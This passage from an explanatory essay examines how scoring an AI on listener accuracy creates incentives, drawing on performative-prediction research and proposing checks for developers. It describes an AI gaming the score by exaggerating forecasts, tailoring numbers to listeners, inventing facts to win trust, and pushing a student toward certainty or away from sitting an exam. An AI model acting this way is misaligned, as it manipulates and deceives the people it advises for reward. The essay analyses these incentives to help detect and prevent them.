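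The best-known case comes from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* discusses it at length. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5*x*, where *x* is her credence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, *x* is 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her lowest possible total Brier score over the eleven questions is 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She is then completely wrong about one child and exactly right about ten, for a total of 1.

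Konek and Levinstein reply that this confuses a belief with the act of adopting it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective records what he buys. If the man takes margarine when the list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, and their value lies in matching the world, whatever else they bring about. Emily's denial that the child is there is therefore a bad belief, even if adopting it produces the most accuracy.

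That seems a good defence of accuracy as a standard for beliefs, but it doesn't justify accuracy as a reward for an AI. Speaking to a listener is an act, and the listener score rates it by its effects. By Konek and Levinstein's account, an agent who acts only for the sake of accuracy should take the bribe. A developer who objects to the invented story has to forbid it separately, for example by rejecting any conversation that contains a fabricated fact, however well the listener scores. Adding more questions to the total makes lying less rewarding but doesn't rule it out.

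### Forecasts that change the outcome

Emily's beliefs affect what the children do, and real people's beliefs can also affect outcomes. A student who expects to pass an exam may study harder, and depositors who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The incentive argument for proper scores assumes that there is no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption openly in 1956: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

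Suppose a student's chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.6*c*, where *c* is her own credence that she will pass. Only a credence of 50% is accurate, because it produces a chance of exactly 50%. Her expected Brier score works out to 0.20 + 0.20*c*(1 − *c*):

| Student's credence | Resulting chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
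| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate credence gets the worst score in the table. An AI can get a better score by making her certain that she will pass or certain that she will fail. Both give the same score, although she is four times as likely to pass when she is certain that she will.

The AI may well have an incentive to discourage her. Suppose she starts at 40% and moves halfway to whatever probability the AI states. If it tells her that she will certainly pass, she ends at 70% and her actual chance of passing is 62%, for an expected score of 0.242 (lower is better). If it tells her that she will certainly fail, she ends at 20% and her actual chance is 32%, for an expected score of 0.232.

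The log score only reduces the problem. It penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily that the AI would not make her certain, but the AI would still do best to leave her at about 84% when her true chance is 70%, or at about 16% when it is 30%.

The AI can also reduce the uncertainty of the event itself by giving advice that affects the outcome. If it persuades the student not to sit the exam, both of them know she will not pass, so her Brier score is a perfect zero.

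### How far proper scores can go wrong

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) work out the general theory in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after it is made, as 50% is for the student. They show that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where another forecast scores better. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the link between forecast and outcome is a smooth curve drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is 0% or 100%.

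The reason follows from the convex curve *G* that defines a proper rule. If a forecast *c* leads to a true chance *r*(*c*), its expected payment is *G*(*c*) + (*r*(*c*) − *c*)*G*′(*c*). The slope of this payment is

*r*′(*c*)*G*′(*c*) + (*r*(*c*) − *c*)*G*″(*c*)

At a fixed point, *r*(*c*) equals *c* and the second term vanishes. The first term remains, so the forecaster gains by moving a little in one direction, unless the forecast has no influence there or happens to sit at the lowest point of *G*. (For the Brier score that point is 50%, which is why the student's case is balanced between the two extremes.)

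Under the Brier score, setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by *r*′(*c*) × (*c* − 0.5), the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. Suppose a man's chance of keeping up an exercise plan for three months is 0.56 + 0.2*c*. The accurate forecast is 70%, which has an expected score of 0.21. The AI gets a slightly better score, 0.207, by convincing him his chance is 76.7% when it is actually 71.3%. The error is modest when influence is this weak, but once the strength of a straight-line influence passes 0.5, the best-scoring forecast jumps to 0% or 100%, as it did for the student, where the strength was 0.6.

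Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The best-scoring forecasts had an average error of 0.10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors over the five outcomes. These are toy cases, but they suggest that noticeable errors would be common wherever forecasts have real influence.

For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows an upper limit on how strongly a forecast can affect the outcome can choose a proper rule that keeps the error as small as they like. The proof uses a curve that grows exponentially, such as one with slope *G*′(*c*) = e^(*Kc*), which reduces the error to *r*′(*c*)/*K*. With *K* = 20, an AI would leave the student believing her chance is 57.5% when it is 54.5%.

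The drawback is that errors at some probabilities matter much more than at others. With *K* = 20, the rule penalizes a small error near 75% about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 25%, so an AI trained this way would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. They also prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

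Even a rule that produced only accurate forecasts could leave the AI with a choice between them. In one of the researchers' examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank.

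### Keeping influence out of the score

No ordinary score handles influence well, so the safest course is to leave out questions where persuasion could change the outcome. These are questions about outcomes that depend on the listener's own effort or choices, such as exams, diets and job applications, or on what many people expect, such as bank runs and shortages.

The second group is easy to overlook because no single conversation changes the outcome. An AI that gives a million depositors the same forecast can bring down a large bank, even though no one depositor could, and training adjusts what the AI tells all of them at once. The developer therefore has to judge the AI's influence across its whole audience.

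For personal outcomes, the developer can test for influence by comparing students who talked to the AI with a control group of comparable students who didn't. If the two groups pass at different rates, the AI has affected the outcome, whether through the students' beliefs or through its advice. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points around a pass rate of 50% requires about 1,570 students in each group. Smaller effects will usually go undetected, so the developer should exclude a question whenever influence is plausible.

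Excluding these questions rules out many of the things people most want to ask about. The developer could still cover these subjects by scoring only cases that the listener can't affect. For example, the student could be asked about last year's pass rate among people with similar practice marks, or about next month's results at a school on the other side of the country. Alternatively, a stranger could read the AI's assessment of the student and forecast her result, while she never sees the assessment. The stranger's score would show whether the assessment is informative, but not how reading it would affect her.

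The training method also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, an AI reaches a fixed point if each update treats the outcomes as given and only adjusts the forecast to match them. Suppose an AI leaves students believing they have an 80% chance of passing. About 68% pass, so it next leaves students at 68%. Then about 61% pass, then 56%, and the forecasts approach 50%. Training on live conversations instead reinforces whatever led to a good score, including any effect on the exam itself. Training on past questions avoids this problem because the AI can't change outcomes that have already happened.

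Other proposals change how the score is awarded. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and describes a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Oesterheld and colleagues find that a prediction market also stays close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in it. An AI that advises a large share of the traders would break that condition.

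### What to look for in the transcript

A transcript can reveal several of these problems when the score alone looks good:

| What the AI does | What it does to the listener score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| States more than it believes | Improves it when listeners discount the AI | The AI's forecast in a separate session |
| Gives different people different numbers | Improves it when people start from different beliefs | Its statements to listeners with different starting points |
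| Gives an honest number with a one-sided case | Improves it when the case offsets her caution | The probability a fresh reader infers without the number |
| Invents a fact to win trust | Improves it if the trust helps on enough other questions | Each factual claim, against sources |
| Advises something that settles the outcome | Improves it by making the event predictable | Any advice that bears on the question |

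The second check gives the clearest sign of deliberate exaggeration. When listeners move halfway toward the AI's stated probability, the best-scoring AI states a probability one percentage point lower for every point higher a listener's starting credence is, while an honest AI's statement doesn't depend on the starting credence. An AI can have good reasons to give different forecasts to people who tell it different things, so the developer should use scripted listeners who offer only a starting probability.

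These checks and the score each catch problems that the other misses. Fact-checking mostly misses the selective truth used in the conspiracy experiments, but the score penalizes it. An exaggerated forecast may leave the listener with exactly the probability she should have, in which case only the transcript reveals the exaggeration. The developer should keep some of the checks out of the training reward, because an AI trained to satisfy all of them may learn to exaggerate in ways they don't cover.

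Li and colleagues raise the unresolved question of whether regulators should require an AI's stated confidence to match its accuracy, or allow well-meant adjustments, including exaggeration, that improve people's decisions. They warn that a developer with a stake in the decision could use the same technique against the user. Their results favour calibrated confidence even on practical grounds, at least when the AI is only slightly better than the person it advises. When the AI is far better, a developer could gain some accuracy by exaggerating, but would be relying on users never finding out.
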